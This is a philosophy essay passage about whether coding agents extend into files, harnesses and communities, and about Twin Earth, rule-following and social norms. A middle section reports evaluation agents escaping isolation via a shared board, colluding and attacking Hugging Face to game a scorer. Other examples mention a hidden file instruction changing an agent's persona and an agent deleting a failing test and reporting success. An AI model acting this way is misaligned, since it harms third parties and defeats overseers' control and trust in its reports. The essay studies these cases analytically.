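A coding agent's file of notes can meet these conditions or fail them, depending on the harness. Suppose that last month's session saved the note about London time. If the harness pastes the whole file into every prompt, the note is always there and the agent doesn't have to search for it. If the agent does have to search, it may never look. It may also read the note and ignore it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a language model with an indexed file system as a single cognitive system, but only if the model uses the files. A model that bypasses them because it is confident in its own answer doesn't form a single system with them.

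Khan and Lipizzi turn the first two conditions into a limit on speed. If looking things up may take at most a fraction β of an agent's time, the number of lookups it can afford in each step of reasoning is

f_max = β/(1 − β) × r/c

where r is the time a step takes and c is the time for one lookup. With β = 0.1 and a step of one second, a store on the same machine allows about 953 lookups per step. A setup that must first send each query to a remote service allows about 0.55, so the agent can't afford even one. On their view only the fast store is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory. By the same measure, Otto's notebook would be long-term memory.

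In one experiment, agents had a fixed amount of time for memory lookups, and the memory store was slowed down. With the fast store, the agents needlessly repeated none of 12 actions. When each lookup took 110 milliseconds, they repeated 7.2 on average. At that speed, the time allowed didn't cover a single lookup. The result therefore mainly shows that agents repeat themselves when they can't check what they have done, and nobody disputes that memory influences what an agent does.

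In another of Khan and Lipizzi's experiments, the agents saved up to 17 items in a fast store but read from it only once in each run. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that this store was not part of the agents' working memory, but they do count a store that the harness consults before every action. The harness consults that store because a programmer wrote code to do so, not because the model has formed a habit of checking its notes, as Otto has. The conditions therefore hold for the model and harness together, but it's much less clear that they hold for the model alone.

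Adams and Aizawa's objection about Otto's notebook also applies to the file. Even a fast, reliable connection may show only that the file influences the agent's thinking. Khan and Lipizzi accept that no measurement of speed could settle this, and claim only that the store serves as what people in their field call working memory. The file presumably fails Adams and Aizawa's test of nonderived content, because an English sentence gets its meaning from the people who use it. Whether the network's inner states would pass is also disputed, and if they wouldn't, the test excludes both the network and the file.

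In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) offers a more modest account, in which thinking is embedded in its surroundings but doesn't extend into them. Someone who wants to speak to a friend, the only other person in the room, can find the friend with a quick look for signs of life and doesn't need a detailed inner picture of the room. Her surroundings make the task easier without becoming part of her mind. Rupert adds that we may need to know about one thing to understand another, even if the first isn't part of the second. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about Germany's economy in the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion.

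If both accounts explain the same behaviour, Rupert recommends the one that changes our assumptions less. They seem to do so for the memory file. If somebody changes "London" to "Tokyo" in the note, the agent will set the wrong time, whether the note is part of the agent or something the agent uses.

Rupert's advice works well for people, because a person without a notebook is still a person and the living body is a natural boundary. It gives less guidance about a coding agent. The network can't act without its harness, so the most conservative choice may already include the harness and whatever it stores. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that some functions people usually consider central to thinking, such as memory and the selection of actions, lie outside the network. Otto's notebook replaces a memory that Inga has in her head, but a coding agent's memory file has no inner counterpart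 to compare it with, because the network can't keep a new fact after the conversation ends.

### A ship's navigation team

Edwin Hutchins went further than Clark and Chalmers in his study of how a team navigates a large ship. Some of the crew take bearings on landmarks while others record them and plot them on a chart, so it takes several people and instruments to work out the ship's position. Rupert reports that Hutchins thinks the team as a whole remembers, perceives and tests hypotheses, and that it can be in a mental state that no member is in. Rupert doesn't rule this out, but he sets it aside because people are much less sure what counts as a mental state in a group than in a person.

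A memory file can play the same role as the chart. One session of the coding agent discovers the problem with London time and writes it down. Another reads the note a month later and fixes the date function, and a reviewer notices a mistake in the fix. Perhaps none of them could have explained the whole solution. The bug may also stay out of the project after every session has ended and the reviewer has left, because the note and the tests remain, and only a description of the whole project explains this.

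The description shows that the system needed to explain a success can be larger than anything the company bought. We can accept this without calling the project an agent, since the project has no obvious way of deciding anything beyond what the people and sessions in it decide.

### Weights, machines and conversations

People who agree on whether files and tools are part of the agent could still disagree about how many agents there are. A company may run one trained network on thousands of machines for thousands of programmers at once. Chalmers considers several answers in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), and Beckmann and Butlin set out these answers and their drawbacks in *Where is the Mind?* (2026).

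| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The mathematical function that the weights define | It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones. |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | One conversation can pass between servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can handle many conversations. |
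| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | The company may switch to another model halfway through. |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last | One individual can then be spread over several different models. |

For Chalmers, the thing people are talking to must process what they type, last through the conversation, and have reasonably coherent apparent beliefs and desires. He chooses the thread, which he regards as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, according to the abstract in Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison of the thread to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which is one cart to the shopper even though many computers around the world may maintain it.

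Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers's account concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out what talking to a language model is like. For a coding agent, the mechanics are arguably what matters, but Chalmers's four candidates omit the tools, permissions and saved notes that the agent needs to get anything done.

Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates. He argues that only the transcript and identical weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network passes much more than words from one token to the next. When Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, computes its prediction at token 101, it can draw on each of the 100 earlier tokens through 8 channels in each of 80 layers, or 64,000 links in total. Some links of this kind carry plans, such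 as Claude's plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit".

They use the same example against the view that the thread is the agent. If the company switches models after the words "His hunger", the new model gets the text but not the plan, so it might end the line with "habit" instead. They therefore think changing the model brings a new mind, if there are minds here at all.

The many links they point to make their reply to Birch look stronger than it is. When a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually processes the transcript again and rebuilds nearly the same inner states, including the plan for "rabbit". Everything those links carry can therefore be recovered from the transcript and the weights, and Birch said the connection consisted of these. The example does show that a transcript and weights determine much more than Birch's description implies.

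Compaction, in which a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, is a problem for Beckmann and Butlin's own view. The model reads a different text and builds different inner states from it, which by their reasoning is at least a partial break. A coding agent on a long job might go through a dozen such breaks in an afternoon, but its programmer would have no reason to think that a dozen agents had worked on the bug. Treating the thread as the agent fits the programmer's view better.

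### The character

A language model's apparent beliefs and wishes vary with the character it is playing. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a conversation with a chatbot is best understood as role play. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name several different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers, so it may never have settled on one. On this account, the network can play many characters, none of which need be its own. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan again stresses how many personas such a system will adopt when prompted.

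Researchers can investigate whether a model has settled on something before it says so, and the planned rhymes show that it sometimes has. There is also evidence that some characters are more stable than role play suggests. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues asked three open models to play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations in each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2, but it took nineteen to account for as much in Llama 3.3. The most important direction in all three models ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the helpful assistant that companies train, to roles like ghost and demon.

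In another experiment they discuss, a direction in the activations tracked which tasks a model preferred. When the model played its usual assistant character, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a fraudulent email. When the model took on an evil persona, the direction became strongly active for the fraudulent email. The direction seems to track the character's preferences, and the network may have no further preferences of its own that persist across characters.

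Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates to the list: a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all the conversations in which a model adopts it. Suppose the coding agent opens a file containing a hidden instruction and starts behaving like a different character. A new agent has taken over if the agent is the persona, but if it is the thread, the same agent has begun to behave badly. Treating the persona as the agent will usually be better for predicting what comes next, since a change of persona explains why the behaviour changes in so many ways at once. Treating the thread as the agent is better for working out what happened, because the thread includes the moment when the coding agent read the file.

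### Groups

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents. For them, an agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. A company or a court can meet this standard, but only if it finds a way to keep its judgements consistent, which majority voting can't guarantee. Suppose three coding agents vote on whether to install a patch, which they should do only if it is both safe and necessary. If one thinks it is both, another thinks it is only safe, and the third thinks it is only necessary, a majority will judge it safe and a majority will judge it necessary, but a majority will also vote against installing it.

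| | Safe? | Necessary? | Install? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each agent's own views are consistent. The group could avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and accepting whatever follows from them. It would then install the patch, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. A group that decides this way can hold a view that most of its members reject, which is why List and Pettit think a group's attitudes aren't just a summary of its members' attitudes.

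### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 is a test case for all of these candidates. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.) Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

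Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended. They looked for a general way to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, with stealing the answers a lesser motive. That conclusion does not settle whether any of these aims were the agents' own.

There were about 1,200 agents if we count runs, but only a few if we count trained networks, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents' behaviour fits the count by runs better. Some found others with exactly the same task and formed teams with these "exact duplicates", treating them as partners they had to share information with. The agents sent each other 70,000 messages, which a single agent wouldn't need to send itself, although it might if it had no memory.

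The group was also arguably one agent, since it had a common aim and a shared store of information. One run acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other runs passed on parts of their assignments, and the group developed signals for telling each other to wait or stop. Some runs agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for what they called the "collective".

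Those experiments are the best evidence for a group agent, but individual agents choosing to cooperate could also explain them. Recruiters looked for runs that had little of their budget left. One recruiter told a run that it had no score to lose and could save hundreds of others, which is an appeal to an individual that cares about its score. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised it was unethical. Wijk and colleagues also describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

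The group also lacked much of what List and Pettit require. Its members shared an aim largely because OpenAI had given many of them the same problem. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and nothing in the investigation suggests the agents had a procedure that committed them all to a single consistent view. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the runs had ended, including all the central coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified, though by then the attack had also turned up little about the scorer. The group looks more like a large, hastily organised project than a company that can outlast its staff.

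The runs are therefore the best candidates for the agents, and their own inclinations explain why they joined, but not how far the attack got. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. OpenAI had assumed that each run was isolated from the others. Testing one run at a time would have given a reasonable measure of what that run could do alone, but would have badly underestimated what it could do once it found the message board.

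## Whether meaning is settled inside the system

When researchers replaced the state for "spider" inside Claude with the one for "ant", the model gave the number of legs an ant has instead. The experiment shows how that state affects the model's answer, but not what makes the state about spiders. According to the internal-content claim, only facts inside the system determine what its states are about, so the states of an exact duplicate would mean the same thing wherever it ran.

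### Methodological solipsism

*Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (Fodor, 1980; reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*) gives the best-known argument for studying minds as if meaning were settled inside them. Fodor held that thinking is computation and that a computation responds only to the form of its symbols, roughly their shape and arrangement. He called this the formality condition. A program that alphabetizes names, for example, works the same way whether or not the names belong to anyone.

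Suppose a computer gets information about its surroundings from sensors that write on its tape. If a demon typed the same characters in order to deceive it, every later step would be the same. Fodor thought SHRDLU, the program that took orders about toy blocks, was already in this position, because there were no blocks. Winograd had arranged the program's memory as it would have been if there were, and Fodor described the result as a computer that "dreams that it's a robot". (One could answer that SHRDLU's statements were true of the simulated blocks.)

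Fodor's positive argument is about explaining behaviour. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. To predict what he will do, we need to know that he thinks of her as Jocasta, since he would behave very differently if he thought of the same woman as his mother. So Fodor wanted psychologists to classify mental states by how people represent things, and he thought that any difference in how they do so must show up in the form of their mental representations.

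Fodor's position is weaker than the claim that content is internal. He accepted that his thoughts about the baseball player Robin Roberts were about Roberts because of how the two men were situated in the world, but he doubted that a science of the mind could use such facts. He argued that psychologists would need chemists to tell them what salt is before they could say what a thought about salt refers to. The same goes for everything else people think about, so psychology would have to wait for all the other sciences to finish. That seems too pessimistic, since biologists could study how bees find nectar before anyone knew what nectar was made of.

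### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam introduced the phrase "methodological solipsism" in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) to attack the assumption that being in a psychological state never requires anyone or anything else to exist. Ordinary jealousy is a counterexample, because being jealous of someone requires that person to exist.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the planet's English speakers call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth have the same feelings and the same words in their heads. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O, and his duplicate's applies to XYZ. If Oscar landed on Twin Earth and called a lake "water", he would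 be making a mistake, though his duplicate wouldn't. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

One objection is that XYZ might be another kind of water. Fodor pointed out that anyone with this intuition can resist the argument. Putnam later allowed, in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, that whether he would treat the Twin Earth word as the same word depends on why he is translating it, though he thought a dictionary should record a difference in meaning. The objection works less well against another of Putnam's examples, in which people on Twin Earth make saucepans out of molybdenum and call the metal "aluminum", because hardly anyone would say that molybdenum is a kind of aluminium.

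Putnam also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference.

### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) kept the physical surroundings the same and changed only how other people use a word. A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, but he thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

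Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his pains and everything that has happened to him are the same until he speaks to the doctor. But in this community, doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh, and dictionaries define it that way. The man's word therefore doesn't mean arthritis, and he doesn't have the false belief that he has arthritis in his thigh. His beliefs differ between the two communities even though everything inside him is the same.

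*Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, by Frances Egan, states the conclusion in terms of "supervenience". Mental content would supervene on a person's inner states if it could differ only when those states differed. According to Egan, Burge thinks his example shows that content can differ even when the inner states are the same.

A critic can reply that the first man never had a false belief about arthritis. Perhaps he had his own notion, which applied to thighs as well as joints, and was mistaken only about the word. But then we would expect him to tell the doctor that he does have arthritis in his own sense of the word. Instead he gives up his view, which suggests that he meant by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it.

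The critic has a stronger case about predicting behaviour. If a small child calls cows and horses "dog", we need to know the child's own category to predict what they will call the next sheep. Likewise, we can use the man's own notion of arthritis to predict which aches he will report as arthritis, even though the community's meaning makes his report wrong.

A coding agent can be in a similar position. Suppose it works out from a company's code that an "active user" is anyone who has logged in this month, and reports 900 of them. If the staff use the term only for paying customers, the report is false. At another company with the same code and records, where the staff use the term for anyone who logs in, an identical report would be true. The agent will normally accept a correction and rewrite its query, as Burge's patient gave up his belief. It's harder to tell whether it does so because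 it meant what the staff mean or because training made it agreeable.

### Two networks with identical weights

An exact duplicate of Oscar is impossible on a planet without water, because human bodies are largely made of it. A trained network does not have this problem, because duplicating it only means copying a file.

Suppose Earth and Twin Earth each train a language model on everything written in English by 1750. Nobody had discovered the chemical difference by then, so the two collections of text match letter for letter. If the engineers on both planets use the same starting values, feed in the text in the same order and remove all other randomness from training, the two networks will have identical weights.

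Someone on each planet asks what to throw on a burning chair, and each model answers "water". The two models' activations are identical. A probe trained on one network would work on the other, and replacing the state for "water" with the one for "sand" would change both answers in the same way. No experiment on the networks alone could show which planet either came from. But if their words refer as Oscar's do, the Earth model's "water" refers to H₂O and the other model's refers to XYZ.

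Suppose someone takes the Earth model's weights to Twin Earth and runs the model there. If a word's origin fixes what it refers to, the model's "water" still refers to H₂O, so its advice to put out fires with water refers to a liquid that the planet doesn't have. But after people there had relied on the model for a century, it would be more natural to say that "water" had come to refer to XYZ, even though the weights had never changed.

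Suppose the two companies' coding agents each query their own "customers" table. Both databases return a count of 412 rows, but one count is out of date. Both agents go through the same steps and report 412 customers, but only one report is true.

A defender of internal content can compare this with two people who each think "I'm ill". Fodor pointed out that one may be right and the other wrong, yet we want to say they are in the same mental state because that explains why they behave alike. Philosophers call what the two thoughts share "narrow content". It's useful for prediction, but it can't be the whole meaning, because whether "I'm ill" is true depends on who is thinking it.

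### Whether text alone can give words a meaning

Fodor denied that a machine that answers baseball questions thereby refers to Robin Roberts. Critics of language models make a similar objection. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, from roughly these premises:

1. Such a system learns only from form, the strings of characters that people write.
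2. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn that connection from form alone, however much of it there is.

Their example, as retold in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), is a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages that two stranded people send each other and eventually impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other person asks for help fighting off a bear, it has no idea what to say.

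The bear example shows less than it seems to, because the octopus had read only the messages of two people, who had presumably said little about fighting bears. Current language models have learned from a lot of writing about bears and can give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could still say that the advice means something only to the person facing the bear.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the second premise in 2022, arguing that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a network can learn from text. People grasp "prime number" and "justice" without seeing or touching either. There is some evidence that networks learn relations of this kind. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3 received a few examples of direction words in a grid made of text. It could then use other direction words correctly, even when the experimenters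 rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction.

But the rotated grid has the same structure as the original, so GPT-3 couldn't have identified north from the relations between the directions alone and needed the examples to do it. The two "water" networks raise the same difficulty. Each word has the same relations to other words in both networks, so on this view it has the same meaning in both, whatever liquid is in the lakes.

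The relations that networks learn can also be unreliable. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 deciphered a simple code in 51% of cases when the answer was a likely sentence, but in only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. In work from 2025, models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme but then made errors in applying it that a person who could give the definition wouldn't make.

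### Referring to Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires a connection to the world, but they deny that a speaker has to learn that connection. In their example, a student named Luke reads a single sentence saying that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only interesting thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to form the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone.

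Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to Luke's belonging to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The words in a language model's training text have a similar history, which the model can't inspect any more than Luke can. They think the model's ordinary use of language counts in its favour, at least at first sight, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer, because that depends on whether the model belongs to the community.

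Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also argue that a model's words refer. But according to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever think the standard theories are too biased towards humans to apply to language models without revision. Saul Kripke's theory of names, for example, requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as others do. If language models have no intentions, we can either conclude that their words don't refer or revise the theory.

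Even if a system's words refer to something, though, that may not show that the system has thoughts about it. A photocopy of Luke's message also contains a word that refers to Peano, but nobody thinks the photocopier has thoughts about him. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish what a model's words refer to from whether the model itself refers to anything.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five things that people call "grounding". They argue that the one that matters here is referential grounding, which connects a state inside the network to the thing it stands for. They think some language models have it because of their causal history, especially after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people judge a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds they prefer. They also argue that a model doesn't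 need images or a body for referential grounding, and that having them wouldn't guarantee it.

On theories like Dretske's and Shea's, a state's content depends partly on why learning preserved it, so feedback could affect that content. If people prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because Canberra is the capital, that fact helps explain why training strengthened the state behind the answer. But people also prefer some answers because they sound right, and a state strengthened for that reason may track only what people like to hear.

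*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Such grounding clearly supports the representation claim, which requires states that stand for things, whether or not the system understands them. It doesn't support the internal-content claim, because it depends on people and cities outside the network.

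In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argue from enactivism that a collection of text can't contain language, because language is something people do together, with their bodies and with something at stake. On this view, text is only a record of that activity. This is a good reason to doubt that a language model is a speaker in the full sense, but a weaker reason to deny that its words refer, because the sign outside an abandoned petrol station still refers to petrol.

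Coding agents have more contact with what they write about than the octopus did. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the words "file" and "delete". But the feedback is mostly more text, and it changes the model's weights only if engineers train the model on it. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment on whether such experience improves a model's representations.

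### Plus and quus

Even if a word has a history and a community, something has to make some uses of it correct and others incorrect. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem, and Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

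x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. She might say that she learned to add by putting two heaps together and counting them, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She might say that she has always been disposed to answer 125. But she is also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime. The sceptic also asked what makes her answer right, and her dispositions determine only which answer she will give.

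On many machines that store whole numbers in 32 bits, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. The circuits alone don't determine whether the machine has added wrongly or has correctly computed a function that matches addition only for smaller numbers. Engineers call this result an overflow error because they wanted addition. The date function in the billing program was likewise wrong only by a standard that people had set.

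Looking inside a language model may not help much either. Van Duijn and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, each for a narrow range of numerical patterns. Such a collection of rules could match addition on every sum anyone has tried and still differ from it on others.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about the woman on her own settles whether she means plus. Other people count her as meaning plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she goes wrong. If she kept answering 5, they would stop treating her as someone who can add.

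But the community has also done only a finite number of sums, so the sceptic can ask whether everyone means quus. It also seems possible for a whole community to make the same mistake, which is hard to explain if agreement makes answers correct. The community view explains how people distinguish mistakes from correct answers in practice, but perhaps not what correctness is.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies the problem to language models. Fenoglio argues that people and models take part in a new kind of "language game", Wittgenstein's term for a shared activity in which words have their use. The game is asymmetric because only people decide whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and an output has no standing until people take it up. Neither more capable models nor better world models would change this. Fenoglio discusses a proposal by the AI researcher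 Yann LeCun for a system whose inner model keeps only the details that matter for its task, but the system's designers would still decide what the task is, and therefore what matters.

Fenoglio is right that a more detailed inner model wouldn't answer the sceptic. But the rule-following problem applies to an isolated person just as much as to an isolated network, so it can't by itself show that only people follow rules. Showing that requires the further premise that models don't take part in the practice of correcting and being corrected. A coding agent already changes its code when a test fails, often with nobody watching. Fenoglio could reply that the test has authority only because people gave it authority, but a child's arithmetic book also gets its authority from people.

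Fenoglio leaves open whether AI systems could take part in such a practice under future institutions. So on both Fenoglio's account and Mandelkern and Linzen's, the answer depends on a model's place in a community, though their conclusions about language models differ.

### Outside content and inside causes

The two networks trained on text from before 1750 show how far apart these views are:

| View | The Earth model's "water" | The Twin Earth model's "water" |
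| --- | --- | --- |
| Text alone gives no meaning (Bender and Koller) | Means nothing to the model | Means nothing to the model |
| Meaning is a role among other concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | Has a certain role | Has the same role |
| A word's history can fix its reference (Mandelkern and Linzen) | H₂O, if the model belongs to the community | XYZ, on the same condition |
| People give outputs their meaning (Fenoglio) | Depends on readers on Earth | Depends on readers on Twin Earth |

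Only the view that a word's meaning is its role among concepts supports the claim that meaning is settled inside the system. It does so by leaving out of the meaning what the word refers to, such as which liquid "water" names.

A defender of the Cartesian picture can give up the claim that content is internal and keep most of the rest. Donald Davidson compared mental states to sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still a condition of the skin, and an identical burn from a lamp would hurt just as much. Similarly, what a state represents can depend on the system's surroundings while the state itself, the vehicle, stays inside the system and produces its behaviour. On one reviewer's reading of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind*, even Burge holds that meanings are in the head, although outside reality partly determines which meanings they are.

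The experiments on trained networks remain valid under this reply, because researchers can find the state for "spider", replace it and correctly predict the new answer without first settling what connects that state to spiders. The reply also explains why a copied model behaves the same way on another server, even if its words now refer to different things.

But if the vehicles alone cause the behaviour, what they represent may seem to make no difference. Both networks answer "water" for the same mechanical reasons, although the liquids differ. According to the representation claim, behaviour happens because inner states stand for things. A critic could now object that the states would have caused the same behaviour without standing for anything.

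The best response is that what a state stands for helps to explain why the behaviour succeeds. The networks' mechanisms are enough to explain why each one produces the word "water". To explain why the advice puts out fires, we also have to mention something outside the network, the liquid that people had used on fires and written about. This fits Shea's requirement that the match between a state and the world should explain how the system performs its task.

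Giving up the internal-content claim means accepting that nobody can work out everything a system means by examining it alone. An engineer might look inside a coding agent and find that it is about to delete "the test database". But if someone has connected that name to the database with the company's live records, the same inner state will lead the agent to delete those records.

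## Whether social practices make something an agent

The name "test database" refers to one database and not another because people in the company set it up that way. Some philosophers reject the independence claim because they think that being an agent also consists partly in relations to other people. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent is answerable to norms, which are standards that make an action right or wrong.
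2. Norms exist only where a community holds its members to them.
3. So being an agent consists partly in having a place in such a community.

Suppose a coding agent can't get a test to pass, so it deletes the test and reports success. The reviewer says it cheated, whereas the owner of a stuck thermostat says only that it is broken. On the view that social practices make something an agent, only an agent can cheat, and cheating exists only because people blame, correct and excuse one another.

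### Heidegger and Haugeland on shared norms

The argument owes most to Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger called the source of everyday norms *das Man*, from the German word for "one", as in "one eats noodles with a fork". Nobody in particular issues such rules, and people mostly follow them without thinking. Interpreters disagree about whether Heidegger was describing a condition of all human action or complaining about conformity. Thonhauser, in *From Conventionalism to Social Authenticity*, thinks Heidegger was doing both.

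Rousse, in *Heidegger, Sociality, and Human Agency*, contrasts two views of social life. On the weak view, each individual mind already contains everything agency needs, and a society is a collection of such individuals. On the strong view, which Rousse finds in Heidegger and defends, nobody could have the core features of human agency without social relations. One of his examples is a cinema projectionist. A projector has its purpose only because some people watch films and others show them, and being a projectionist makes sense only among audiences, theatre managers and people who deliver the reels. The projectionist dims the lights before raising the curtain because that is what one does, without first looking inward and choosing a principle.

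In *Heidegger on Being a Person*, Haugeland (1982) tries to show how norms could arise among creatures that can't yet think or talk. The creatures imitate their neighbours and punish those who act differently, so their habits gradually cluster, much as sociable grazing animals form herds. Haugeland calls these clusters norms because the creatures punish anyone who strays from them. A norm differs from a convention such as driving on the right, which each driver has a selfish reason to follow once the others do, because punishment can sustain a norm even if it benefits nobody.

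Norms also give tools their proper uses. Someone who carves graffiti with a screwdriver is misusing it, however well the carving turns out. According to Haugeland, an ape that reaches for bananas with a stick may fail to get them, but it can't misuse the stick, because apes have no norms about what sticks are for.

In his view, a person is a unit that the community holds accountable. He imagines a community whose members are whole beehives, in which a bee from one hive visits a forbidden flower. If stinging any bee in that hive makes the whole hive change its behavior, the other hives can correct it by stinging bees other than the one that strayed, and the visit counts as something the hive did. He compares this to spanking a child's bottom for a theft its fingers committed. Having a role in the community is not enough to make something a person, since hammers have roles too, and nobody censures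 a hammer for performing badly.

### Brandom's scorekeeping

In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom (2015) groups the early Heidegger with the later Wittgenstein and the American pragmatists because they all approached language as a social practice. In his own theory, conversation is a game of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, to which she may or may not be entitled. The players keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements and update them as the conversation goes on. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, as *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) explains.

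Suppose the coding agent writes that its date function now works for every year. This commits the agent to the claim that the function works for 2100, which is divisible by four but isn't a leap year. The reviewer asks whether the agent checked. If the agent tested only 2028, it isn't entitled to its claim about every year, but it is still committed to that claim until it takes it back.

Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't treat "red" as a reason to say "coloured", or as a reason not to say "green". A language model does much better than the parrot, since it can draw out what its claims imply, defend them and withdraw them. Fenoglio leaves all verdicts on a model's outputs to people. Drawing on Brandom, Fenoglio argues that models can make moves in the game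 of giving and asking for reasons, but that keeping score, which means tracking what speakers are committed and entitled to, requires taking part in mutual assessment.

An AI agent that reviews other agents' code does something close to tracking which claims they are entitled to make. It asks for evidence and rejects a patch when the tests don't support what the submitting agent claims about it. If the reviewer still doesn't count as a participant in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, that must be because nobody can hold it to its own verdicts. The disagreement about AI is then about what holding it to them would involve.

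### Suchman and Agre on describing machines

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox, reached a related view by watching people use machines. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes people struggling with a photocopier that gave computerised instructions. The machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and it matched these to a plan its designers had written. When users did something the designers hadn't expected, they still read the next instruction as a reply to what they had just done, so much of the sense in the exchange came from the users.

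In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre took from Suchman the idea that a plan is just one thing people may use in deciding what to do, and never dictates their actions the way a program dictates a computer's. He applied the same thinking to AI research in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), where he claims that the field's practical aim is to build systems whose workings people can describe with words like "planning" and "reasoning". Each of these words has a formal definition, which lets a programmer write the program, and an everyday meaning, which is partly why the result seems like an achievement.

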